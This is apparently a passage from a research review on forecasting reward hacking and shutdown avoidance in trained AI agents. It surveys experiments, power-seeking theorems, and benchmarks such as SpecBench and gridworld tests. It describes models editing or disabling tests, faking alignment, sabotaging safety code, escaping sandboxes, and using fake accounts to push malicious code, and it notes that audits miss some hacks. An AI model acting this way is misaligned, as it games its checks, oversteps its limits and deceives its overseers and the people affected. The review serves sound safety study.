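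By the end of ordinary training with the loophole, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time when it could. Without access to the tests, it solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained with no loophole. It had probably not lost that much skill, because it solved 57.3% of the problems in another set, HumanEval, compared with 68.2% for the copy.

### Earlier fine-tuning and model family

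In *Countdown-Code*, models must combine given numbers to reach a target. They write the answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. They can edit both, so they can also change the target or make the test always return true. The arithmetic is easy to check, so the researchers know the exact true reward of every attempt.

Of eight models from the Qwen and Llama families trained with reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack the reward. Qwen2.5-7B did not, although it is larger than Qwen2.5-3B.

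The researchers then took the models that had stayed honest and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking in over 96% of attempts. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with that model, hacking stayed near zero throughout.

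Fewer than 200 examples among thousands therefore determined whether this model would hack, and measuring its hacking rate just before reinforcement learning would hardly have revealed the difference. But the effect depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest after being trained on the same examples, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20% of the time.

In a separate test on three smaller models, the researchers kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Hacking started later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and all versions ended up hacking about 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking about 19% of the time at the 5% share and roughly 50% at the higher shares.

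Earlier examples also affected which hack a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of o4-mini cheating, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned by trial and error, changed the target number to one it could reach. In a causal diagram, the test and the target number are separate variables that each have a path to the reward, so the path criterion doesn't predict which one a model will tamper with.

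### Production training

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models that learned to reward hack in the company's own coding environments later misbehaved on unrelated tasks. According to Countdown-Code's summary of the findings, the models pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's training, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. In another version, only synthetic documents used in earlier training described the loopholes. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either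 of its two runs. In a series of runs with the larger Olmo model, a weaker KL penalty made hacking start sooner, as one would expect from the formula for the penalized optimum.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, one hacking run of Olmo-7B did so 65% of the time and one of Olmo-32B did so 15% of the time. Most other tests showed little change. For two of the four models, the documents had raised the overall misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, so hacking can't account for all of the change.

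Golechha and colleagues also saw runs in which the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to almost zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly. Defining onset as the first crossing of 50% would leave out the second rise in hacking.

In production training, developers may not know what hack to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and it kept raising a reward for honesty by adding more caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour and changed the environments. A later review flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

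Anthropic also trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments with known loopholes to see what else would change. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training. This supports a link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour more directly than the work with open models, though the experiment used far more hackable environments than a normal training run would.

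### What a forecast of onset requires

SimHack could not have predicted what happened to Mythos Preview. It fits separate values for each training problem, so it needs reference runs on the same problems with the same loophole. It also needs a detector that can label every attempt as honest or a hack. SimHack's designers had both because they built the loopholes themselves.

A developer with a reliable detector could often close the loophole instead. The researchers reply that complex environments have more loopholes than anyone can fix, and that punishing detected hacks during training may teach a model to hide them. SimHack is therefore most useful for loopholes that developers can monitor but cannot easily remove.

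Very rare hacks are also hard to forecast. The starting rates were estimated from about a million attempts, but only 1,024 per problem. If a hack never appears on a problem, SimHack still gives it a small positive probability to keep the log-odds finite. If a hack never appears on any problem, its forecast would depend on that arbitrary number.

Models also sometimes fail to pursue an incentive within any feasible amount of training. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models against an insecure checker and compared its rewards with those from a secure one. The gap between the two grew about five times more slowly than the models' reward, and part of it came from honest but faulty solutions that the insecure checker accepted. No run that the group could feasibly study reached a high rate of hacking. In other work, EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits while they were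 still too rare to observe directly. Early in training, its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

Once training has started, predictions of when reward hacking will take over can use more information. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tasks whose tests had three loopholes. During training, they regularly showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit any difference. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before hacking became frequent.

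Checkpoints that did well on these questions but rarely hacked tended to be followed by checkpoints that hacked often, so scores on the questions gave a warning that the hacking rate alone did not. In one example, the model first used an exploit at step 40, mistaking it for a correct solution, and by step 140 its output described the solution as wrong but said it would pass. Beigi and colleagues' measurements require checkpoints from the run itself but no reference runs. Their method can help developers decide when to stop a run, whereas SimHack can help them choose a recipe before starting one.

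## Shutdown avoidance and power-seeking in agents that are not optimal

Forecasts of reward hacking draw on recorded training runs, but the expectation that AI agents will resist shutdown rests much more on theory.

A causal influence diagram can show that an agent may have an instrumental control incentive on its off switch, but not whether the best policy is to disable the switch, press it or leave it alone. The power-seeking theorems address this question by comparing how many reward functions favour each choice.

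### Most reward functions favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move the agent between them. Shutdown is usually a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

If the agent's objective is its average reward over a very long future, only where it settles matters. For any reward function under which it does best to shut down, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could settle gives a reward function under which it does better to stay on. Each reward function that favours shutdown has its own partner, so such functions can't be in the majority.

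The orbit of a reward function is the set of versions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states. "Most" here means that in every orbit, at least as many versions favour staying on as favour shutting down.

Turner and colleagues also define how much power an agent has in a state s:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward, and γ is the discount factor. R(s) is the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over a range of reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total to a per-step value. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws,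 and one that can settle in any of 99 states has a power of 0.99.

More power isn't always worth the trouble. Turner and colleagues include an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

We can infer little about trained agents from the theorem, because it covers optimal policies and, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Under the near-optimality bound, whether a nearly optimal agent must avoid shutdown depends on how much more reward it can get by staying on. Counting reward functions doesn't measure that difference.

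The count also gives every version of a reward function the same weight, though designers try to choose good ones. And it leaves out training, so it can't show what goal an agent would end up with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove this.

### Agents that a change of reward can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They treat an agent as a procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as the reward function for its training, and produces an outcome. P(B | θ) is the probability that the outcome falls in the set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement φ of the parameter reverses the result whenever A is more likely:

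if P(A | θ) > P(B | θ), then P(B | φθ) > P(A | φθ)

A rearrangement might swap the rewards for two outcomes. Suppose n rearrangements each turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, even from different starting parameters. Each parameter that favours A then has n partners that favour B, none of which it shares with another parameter that favours A. Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

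Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. Pac-Man can die by running into a ghost, or survive and eat a cherry or an apple. The rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and there are six ways to assign them:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survival |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survival |
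| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival |

An agent that maximizes reward dies under two assignments and survives under four, so n is 2.

The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. In another of the paper's examples, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves it, so n is 5. An agent that walks into the ghost regardless of the parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

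The result also depends on what the parameter can redirect the agent towards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose an agent playing the game has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameter assigns a reward to each move and the agent picks the highest, four fifths of the possible orderings make it choose another move and die. If the parameter instead assigns rewards to what the agent sees much later in the game, most orderings make it climb down, because nearly all of those later scenes require it to be alive. Both agents are retargetable, but only the second tends to survive. Predicting shutdown avoidance therefore requires knowing whether training can redirect an agent towards distant consequences or only towards particular actions.

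Turner and Tadepalli also ask whether an agent will leave the game's first room when it gets a fixed reward for each type of item it holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave whatever the item rewards are, so changing them can't redirect it. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms and find a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for games like this one, can probably reach far more of the level, so it should be possible to redirect it to many more outcomes.

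The argument about these algorithms is partly informal, and the middle case is weaker than it looks. A single swap shows only that at least half of the orderings make the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli also list holding both the sword and a key among the outcomes outside the first room. An agent that could get both would always do better to leave if both had positive value, so nobody would need to redirect it.

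Still, the example gives a reason why a predicted behaviour could be missing in weak systems and common in strong ones. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to fetch the sword is present for DQN whenever the sword is worth the most, but DQN never gets far enough to act on it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful algorithm must be able to train agents for many tasks. But if developers could train an agent to accept shutdown whatever its task, its response to the off switch would not be retargetable, even if the rest of its behaviour was.

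### Shutdown in a situation the agent has never seen

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward it was trained on. Training does not fully determine this goal. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

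One example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. The shutdown state pays its reward once. The agent can return to some of the other states again and again, and V is the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted. The proof has four steps:

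1. Rewards for states that never came up in training don't affect the rewards the agent received there. Swapping two of them therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another.
2. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. The reward for shutdown must then be at least V times the reward for the other state. If V is more than 1, it must also be the larger of the two rewards.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger reward V times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down, so it stays on.
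4. If there are n states for which this works, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour staying on. At least n out of every n + 1 goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

For example, suppose shutdown is worth 20 and a state with V = 10 is worth 1. The agent gets 20 if it shuts down and 10 if it stays on, so it does better to shut down. After the swap, it does better to stay on, because it gets 200 that way and only 1 from shutting down. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

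More states qualify when the agent looks further ahead. If the agent can stay in any state it reaches, V is more than 1 for every state within 22 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, and within 459 steps at 0.99. At a discount factor of zero, no state qualifies, so the theorem gives no reason to expect shutdown avoidance from an agent as short-sighted as MONA's training is meant to produce.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, chosen at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is high, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They invite others to relax these assumptions.

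The first step of the proof also seems to need the reverse of that last assumption, that the agent cannot reach the new region from a training state. Otherwise, a large reward in the new region could have made the agent's training behaviour suboptimal. The proof fails for an agent that values all unfamiliar states at zero, because swapping their values changes nothing. Such an agent has no reason to avoid shutdown or to seek it.

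The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to defend. Taken literally, it isn't well defined, because there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded range of rewards. The argument needs only a weaker assumption, that two goals are equally likely if they differ only by a swap of rewards in unseen states. But how a neural network treats unseen states depends on what it has learned. In CoinRun, the agent extended a simple rule to the new levels, although an enormous number of stranger goals would have fitted its training just as well.

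### Whether counting goals predicts anything

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the newest and fullest version of this objection. An agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2, it will shut down, even if most ways of reassigning those numbers would have made it stay on. Counting those reassignments is informative only if a small change in the agent's design or training could easily have produced one of them.

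A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are n goals that avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it, but training makes each accepting goal w times as likely as each avoiding one. The probability of avoidance is then:

n / (n + w)

With n = 9, even odds between goals (w = 1) give a probability of 90%, while w = 81 gives 10%. If n is a million, w must also be a million to bring the probability down to 50%. The theorem gives a lower limit for n under its assumptions. Nobody has a comparable figure for w, and developers who train their agents to accept shutdown are trying to make w as large as possible.

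Even n depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three other places to settle, the best of the 100 states is in Dreamland under 97% of rearrangements. The reasoning that predicts shutdown avoidance therefore also predicts that most agents would choose to stay in Dreamland forever. If so, developers have an easy way to make agents retire. But the prediction may be wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, and in that case counting states is a poor guide to shutdown as well.

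One answer is to count only differences that could affect how well the agent achieves its goal. In the Montezuma's Revenge example with item rewards, a thousand extra rooms don't count if they contain no new items. This deals with Dreamland, but only if someone already knows which features of the world matter to the agent, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge.

Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection that some reward functions are more likely than others. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar reply that training only determines what happens in the states it covers. If developers include shutdown in training, the theorem doesn't apply to those shutdowns, but it still applies to shutdowns in unfamiliar circumstances.

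Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help most people with their plans, but few of them rob banks, because they care about other things too. Nor does wanting some power imply wanting enough to disempower humanity. As evidence that trained systems weigh competing aims, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model can give an acceptable answer, but not how it would act after training that rewarded unacceptable behaviour. In the coding experiments, several models that began by solving problems honestly later stopped doing so.

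Turner later became a harsh critic of the theorems. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the optimal-policy results, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reason was that the post presents an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. As Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote, reward changes a network's parameters during training, but it doesn't ensure that the trained network will try to obtain reward in new situations. In the 2023 note, Turner says that the joint paper with Tadepalli treats reward more realistically.

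Krakovna and Kramar's theorem avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't assume that the agent's goal is the training reward. It still assumes that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing some reward function. This assumption is weak, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, but that also means the theorem predicts nothing until someone specifies which reward functions are likely. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which would favour the base policy's existing behaviour around shutdown.

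### Language models and an off switch

The gridworlds that Çağatan and Zhao converted to text include one with an off switch. The agent has to reach a goal, and a tile marked "I" may shut it down on the way. The designers want an agent that neither avoids nor disables the switch.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four 2025 models without training them on the tasks: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it acts. The prompt included a map, the agent's symbol, and the possible moves, but not the goal or the rewards. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world. The table gives the average true reward followed by the average proxy reward.

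| Model | Off switch | Boat race | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 / −46.6 | −14.0 / −19.0 | 3.6 / 10.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 / −33.4 | 12.7 / 9.4 | 3.4 / 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 / −8.9 | −9.1 / −19.9 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 / −1.6 | 48.4 / 24.1 | 3.8 / 7.8 |
| Approximate maximum | 40 / 40 | 45 / 50 | 15 / 55 |

On the off-switch task, the Thinking model's true reward was about as high as possible, but Çağatan and Zhao found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the "I" tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, when the episode shut it down, inferred that it must have picked the item up. Someone who saw only the true reward might wrongly conclude that the model accepts shutdown, contrary to what the power-seeking theorems suggest for most goals. Its proxy reward was probably low because an agent that has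 shut down never reaches the goal.

The low scores of the two GPT models are no better as evidence that they resist shutdown, because a model that can't find the goal will score badly however it responds to the off switch. GPT-4.1-mini earned about −46 on both measures, close to what an agent would get by wandering until the 50-step limit if each step subtracted 1 point.

The theorems predict that most goals favour avoiding shutdown if the agent knows what shutdown is and how to avoid it. None of the four scores tests this prediction. A fairer test would ask the model what the tile does, then tell it and see whether its route changes. Moving the tile off the shortest path would also help, because a model trying to collect the tile would have a reason to detour to it, while a model that accepts interruption would not.

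In the tomato world, the agent is supposed to water plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. This is a standard example of an incentive to control one's own observations. Three of the models earned more proxy reward than true reward, which Çağatan and Zhao consider consistent with exploiting the bucket. But GPT-5-mini collected less than a quarter of the available proxy reward. Deliberate use of the bucket should have earned far more, so the model may have used it only occasionally, and perhaps by accident. The Instruct model's two scores were equal, so it probably never benefited from the bucket. It may have watered the plants as intended, or it may never have come across the bucket.

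On the boat race, the Thinking model completed laps. In one episode, GPT-5-mini wandered until about step 36, then moved back and forth between two tiles, and it carried on even though its reasoning mentioned the oscillation. More computation helped only modestly. A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5-mini's true reward from 12.7 to 21.2, and a longer output limit didn't help the Instruct model. Telling the Instruct model to complete laps raised its true reward from −9.1 to 22.0, so part of its apparent reward hacking came from not being told the task. It still did much worse than the Thinking model, which wasn't given that instruction.

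### Early competence and lock-in

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the worlds. They did not train on the off-switch or tomato worlds, so those results don't show what optimization would do there. Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum in every world and showed no sign of a gap between proxy and true reward, so training on the proxy reward produced the gap seen later.

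The clearest case besides the boat race is a world where the supervisor is sometimes absent. A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and a longer, safe path goes around it. Crossing the tile always lowers the true reward, but it lowers the proxy reward only in episodes with a supervisor. The models took the short path from early in training, and Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never discovered the safe one.

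They attribute this result to the models' initial competence. A standard reinforcement learning agent begins by moving at random, so it tries many routes, including bad ones. A language model can read the map, so it goes straight to the nearest source of reward. In these runs GRPO compared only four attempts at a time, so if all four took the short path, it had nothing better to reinforce. If the safe route turns up in 1 of 1,000 attempts, only 0.4% of groups contain it. The safe route earns more than the short path only when the supervisor is present. Otherwise it earns slightly less because it takes more steps, so training discourages it.

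"Competence" here means the ability to read the map and pursue a goal, since the models' scores before training were very poor. Çağatan and Zhao base the explanation on the routes the models took. A more direct test of the explanation would use the same worlds to train agents that lack this ability.

Several attempts to encourage exploration failed. A prompt to consider unexplored areas delayed the unsafe policy but didn't prevent it. Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last two made no difference. A small bonus for varied outputs didn't change the strategies the models settled on, and a bonus ten times larger made their output incoherent. Such a bonus makes individual words less predictable, which is a poor way to get a model to follow a different route for many steps.

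In another world, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, which ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which looks like the opposite of shutdown avoidance. They had mistaken the water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. Each step gave a reward of -1, so entering the water early scored higher than searching for a long time without finding the goal. This illustrates why Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has to exclude negative rewards. At 14 billion parameters, one run learned to reach the goal, but the others didn't do so reliably. In the fourth world, where the layout changes between training and testing, training worked well at every model size.

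Larger models may also have learned something different in the absent-supervisor world. The two successful runs with 7 billion parameters ended with a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. At 14 billion parameters, the figures were about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at the larger size, but these rounded figures give a gap of 15 at both sizes. They interpret both results as the same lock-in.

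But the largest model probably learned to take the safe path when the supervisor was present and the short path when it wasn't, much as evolution strategies did in Langlois and Everitt's simulation task. Its proxy reward of 40 is about the maximum, which an agent that incurred the penalty in every supervised episode could hardly reach. The untrained GPT-5-mini took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present, and it scored 28 and 13, much like the 7-billion-parameter model. If the largest model did respond to the supervisor, it had the same 15-point gap as a model that ignored the supervisor. Separate scores for supervised and unsupervised episodes would settle whether it did.

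## Whether a diagram can forecast the behaviour of stronger systems

Çağatan and Zhao had results from four model sizes, and it was still hard to tell whether the largest model had learned the same thing as the others. Someone forecasting the behaviour of stronger systems has no results from those systems. For example, a forecaster might draw a diagram for today's coding agents and find a path from the agent's actions through the test file to the reward. Most of today's agents leave the file alone, but the forecaster predicts that stronger ones will edit it.

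The prediction needs five premises:

1. The diagram fits the way developers will train the stronger system.
2. The behaviour still has a positive payoff gap there.
3. The learning algorithm reveals the incentive.
4. Training can reach the behaviour from where it starts.
5. Nothing else in training outweighs the gain.

If all five premises hold, the system will pursue the incentive after enough training, though the premises don't specify how much is enough. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be only 33%. If one failed, the system might still edit the file, for example because it had picked up the habit on other tasks, but the argument would no longer be a reason to expect it.

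### The graph and the payoff gap

The best reason to trust an old diagram is that much of it follows from design decisions, as Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper. If developers let an agent write to the folder that holds the tests, there is an arrow from its actions to the test file, however capable the agent is. But Everitt and colleagues also warn that it is hard to express changing relationships in a causal diagram, and developers change training environments whenever they find a hack.

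Strong agents also find causal paths that the diagram leaves out. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes from machine learning researchers, including cases where a system did something its developers had thought impossible. They argue that large pretrained models have not solved this problem and can make it worse. The anecdotes can't show how often it happens, since the researchers chose them for being surprising.

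In a 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, and a diagram of the simulated network would not have included that developer.

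The first premise is easy to test for a variable on the diagram. Someone can swap the test file by hand in the new environment and see whether the reward changes. If no swap changes it, the forecast has failed before training begins.

The payoff gap depends on the tasks at least as much as on the model. A model that programs better gains less by cheating on the same problems, but developers tend to give better models harder problems, because a model learns little from tasks it always passes. A forum post, *We need to RL less*, blames reward hacking on training at the edge of a model's competence, and suggests tasks that the model passes about a quarter of the time. On those tasks, a hack that always passes would still earn 0.75 more than honest work on average. Easier tasks would still help, because four honest passes in a group of 16 would cut a hack's GRPO score to 1.5, from 3.9 when the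 hack is the only pass.

Longer tasks may also cause the gap to persist. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

A detector can make the gap negative, but harder tasks require a better detector. Suppose cheating passes 90% of the time and the agent earns nothing when the detector catches it. If honest work passes 80% of the time, catching one cheat in eight is enough. If honest work passes 20% of the time, the detector has to catch almost four in five. A stronger agent may also be harder to catch.

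To test this premise, developers can tell the new model to cheat on some attempts and work honestly on others, then compare the two average rewards on each problem. If honest work earns at least as much on every problem, training on those problems gives the model no incentive to cheat.

### What training can find, and what can hold it back

Ordinary reinforcement learning reveals incentives whose benefits arrive within a task, so longer tasks reveal more of them. Suppose an agent changes a file in the morning and benefits in the afternoon. The algorithm credits the change if the whole day is one training episode, but it may not if each hour is a separate episode.

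Developers can shorten the horizon again, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and some incentives are for behaviour that is rewarded only after the task ends. Developers can check whether the algorithm reveals a given incentive by planting a harmless behaviour whose reward arrives by the same route. The behaviour would have to be common enough to give the algorithm plenty of examples. If training still doesn't increase it, the algorithm is probably keeping incentives of that kind from showing in the agent's behaviour.

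Prime Intellect make the best case for the forecast on whether training can reach a rare behaviour. They argue that no starting rate of hacking is low enough to be safe, because training only takes longer to reach rare hacks. Stronger models also already know more exploits, and Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable. But competence can also narrow what a model tries, as it may have done for Çağatan and Zhao's models. Similarly, a model that programs well might never come across a hack if nearly all its honest attempts pass.

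Asking the untrained model to perform the behaviour helps to forecast whether training will produce it. If the model can't do it even with instructions, training is unlikely to produce it soon. If it can, but never does so unprompted, the outcome depends mostly on how many attempts training includes. A long run in which the behaviour never appears refutes the premise that training will find it in a run of that length. A forecast should state the expected length in advance, because otherwise the forecaster can always claim that a longer run would produce the behaviour.

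Developers put much of their effort into making the last premise false. They penalize distance from the base policy, train on examples of good conduct, reward honesty, and discard runs that go wrong. These measures can work, but measures strong enough for one model may be too weak for the next. In the worked calculation, a KL penalty weight of 0.0145 held cheating at 50% when the payoff gap was 0.1. If harder tasks raise the gap to 0.4, the same weight allows cheating in almost every attempt, and holding it at 50% takes four times the weight.

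Throwing away bad runs is also a form of selection, and it favours hacks that auditors miss. Suppose 20% of runs produce a model that hacks. If auditors catch 90% of these models, 2.4% of the models that survive are hackers. If they catch only half, 11% of the survivors are hackers.

The cleanest way to test the premise that nothing else in training outweighs the gain from hacking is to train the same model on the same hackable tasks with and without the part of training that might outweigh it. If the model learns to hack only without that part, the premise is false.

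### Three meanings of "stronger"

People call a system stronger when it can do more, when training has pushed it harder towards a particular reward, or when its developers have written a better reward. These changes can have opposite effects on the same behaviour, as they do for the coding agent. Each row of the table starts with cheating in 1 of 1,000 attempts and follows the idealized learning curve.

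| What changes | Honest work passes | Cheating passes | Training steps | Final cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 90% | 69 | 50% |
| Twice as much training | 80% | 90% | 138 | 99.9% |
| Better at honest work | 95% | 90% | 69 | 0.003% |
| Better at honest work and at cheating | 95% | 100% | 69 | 3.1% |
| Better at both, but on harder tasks | 60% | 100% | 69 | Almost 100% |
| Grader rejects half of the edited tests | 80% | 45% | 69 | Almost 0% |

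The diagram has the same three arrows in every row. Stronger systems will cheat more if "stronger" means twice as much training, but not if it means better at programming on the same tasks. Successive commercial models usually differ in all of these ways at once, so a change in their behaviour doesn't show which difference caused it.

### What SpecBench measures

*SpecBench* is the best-known result that seems to contradict the forecast. It has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see and run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features, so a database that passed separate tests for joins and grouping must do both in one query. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

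Stronger models, ranked by their scores on a general knowledge test called MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. But models of every strength scored about 100% on the visible tests, so the gap is just the share of hidden tests that the program fails, and a better programmer will fail fewer.

An agent that memorizes the visible tests can score worse on the hidden ones, but so can an honest, mediocre programmer whose features work separately and break when combined. *SpecBench* attributes any such gap to gaming because a correct program would pass both sets, which overlooks honest mistakes. Some agents did cheat on purpose, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, but the average gap doesn't show how common such cases were. *SpecBench* is therefore good evidence that stronger models write better software and weaker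 evidence that they cheat less.

The benchmark also varied how hard agents optimized for the visible tests, using an outer program that asked each agent to revise its code many times. The gap didn't shrink, and in several setups it grew late in the search. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the largest gap came from a strategy that always kept the version with the best visible score. Within this benchmark, greater capability and greater optimization pressure therefore had different effects on the gap.

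The gap was also larger on bigger projects. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers respond to better models by giving them bigger projects, the two trends could cancel out.

### Hacking rates in successive models

Impossible tasks are a useful complement to *SpecBench* because better programming can't raise the honest score on them. Evaluators might create such a task by writing tests that contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Most of the figures that can be compared across released models come from Anthropic. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and the earlier Opus 4.6.

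Later models have been tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports how often they used credentials or files from outside it.

| Test | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) |
| Same, with a prompt against hacking | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 20.0% (Mythos Preview) |
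| Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% (Opus 4.6) | 13.3% (Mythos Preview) |
| Same, with a prompt against hacking | 31.6% (Opus 4.6) | 3.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| Use of material from outside the sandbox | 39% (Mythos 5) | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |

All of these rates fell, but some of the differences may be noise. The four coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts per condition. If there were only 40, the difference between 45.0% and 37.5% is three attempts. The drop in the sandbox test is far too large to be noise, unless there were very few scenarios.

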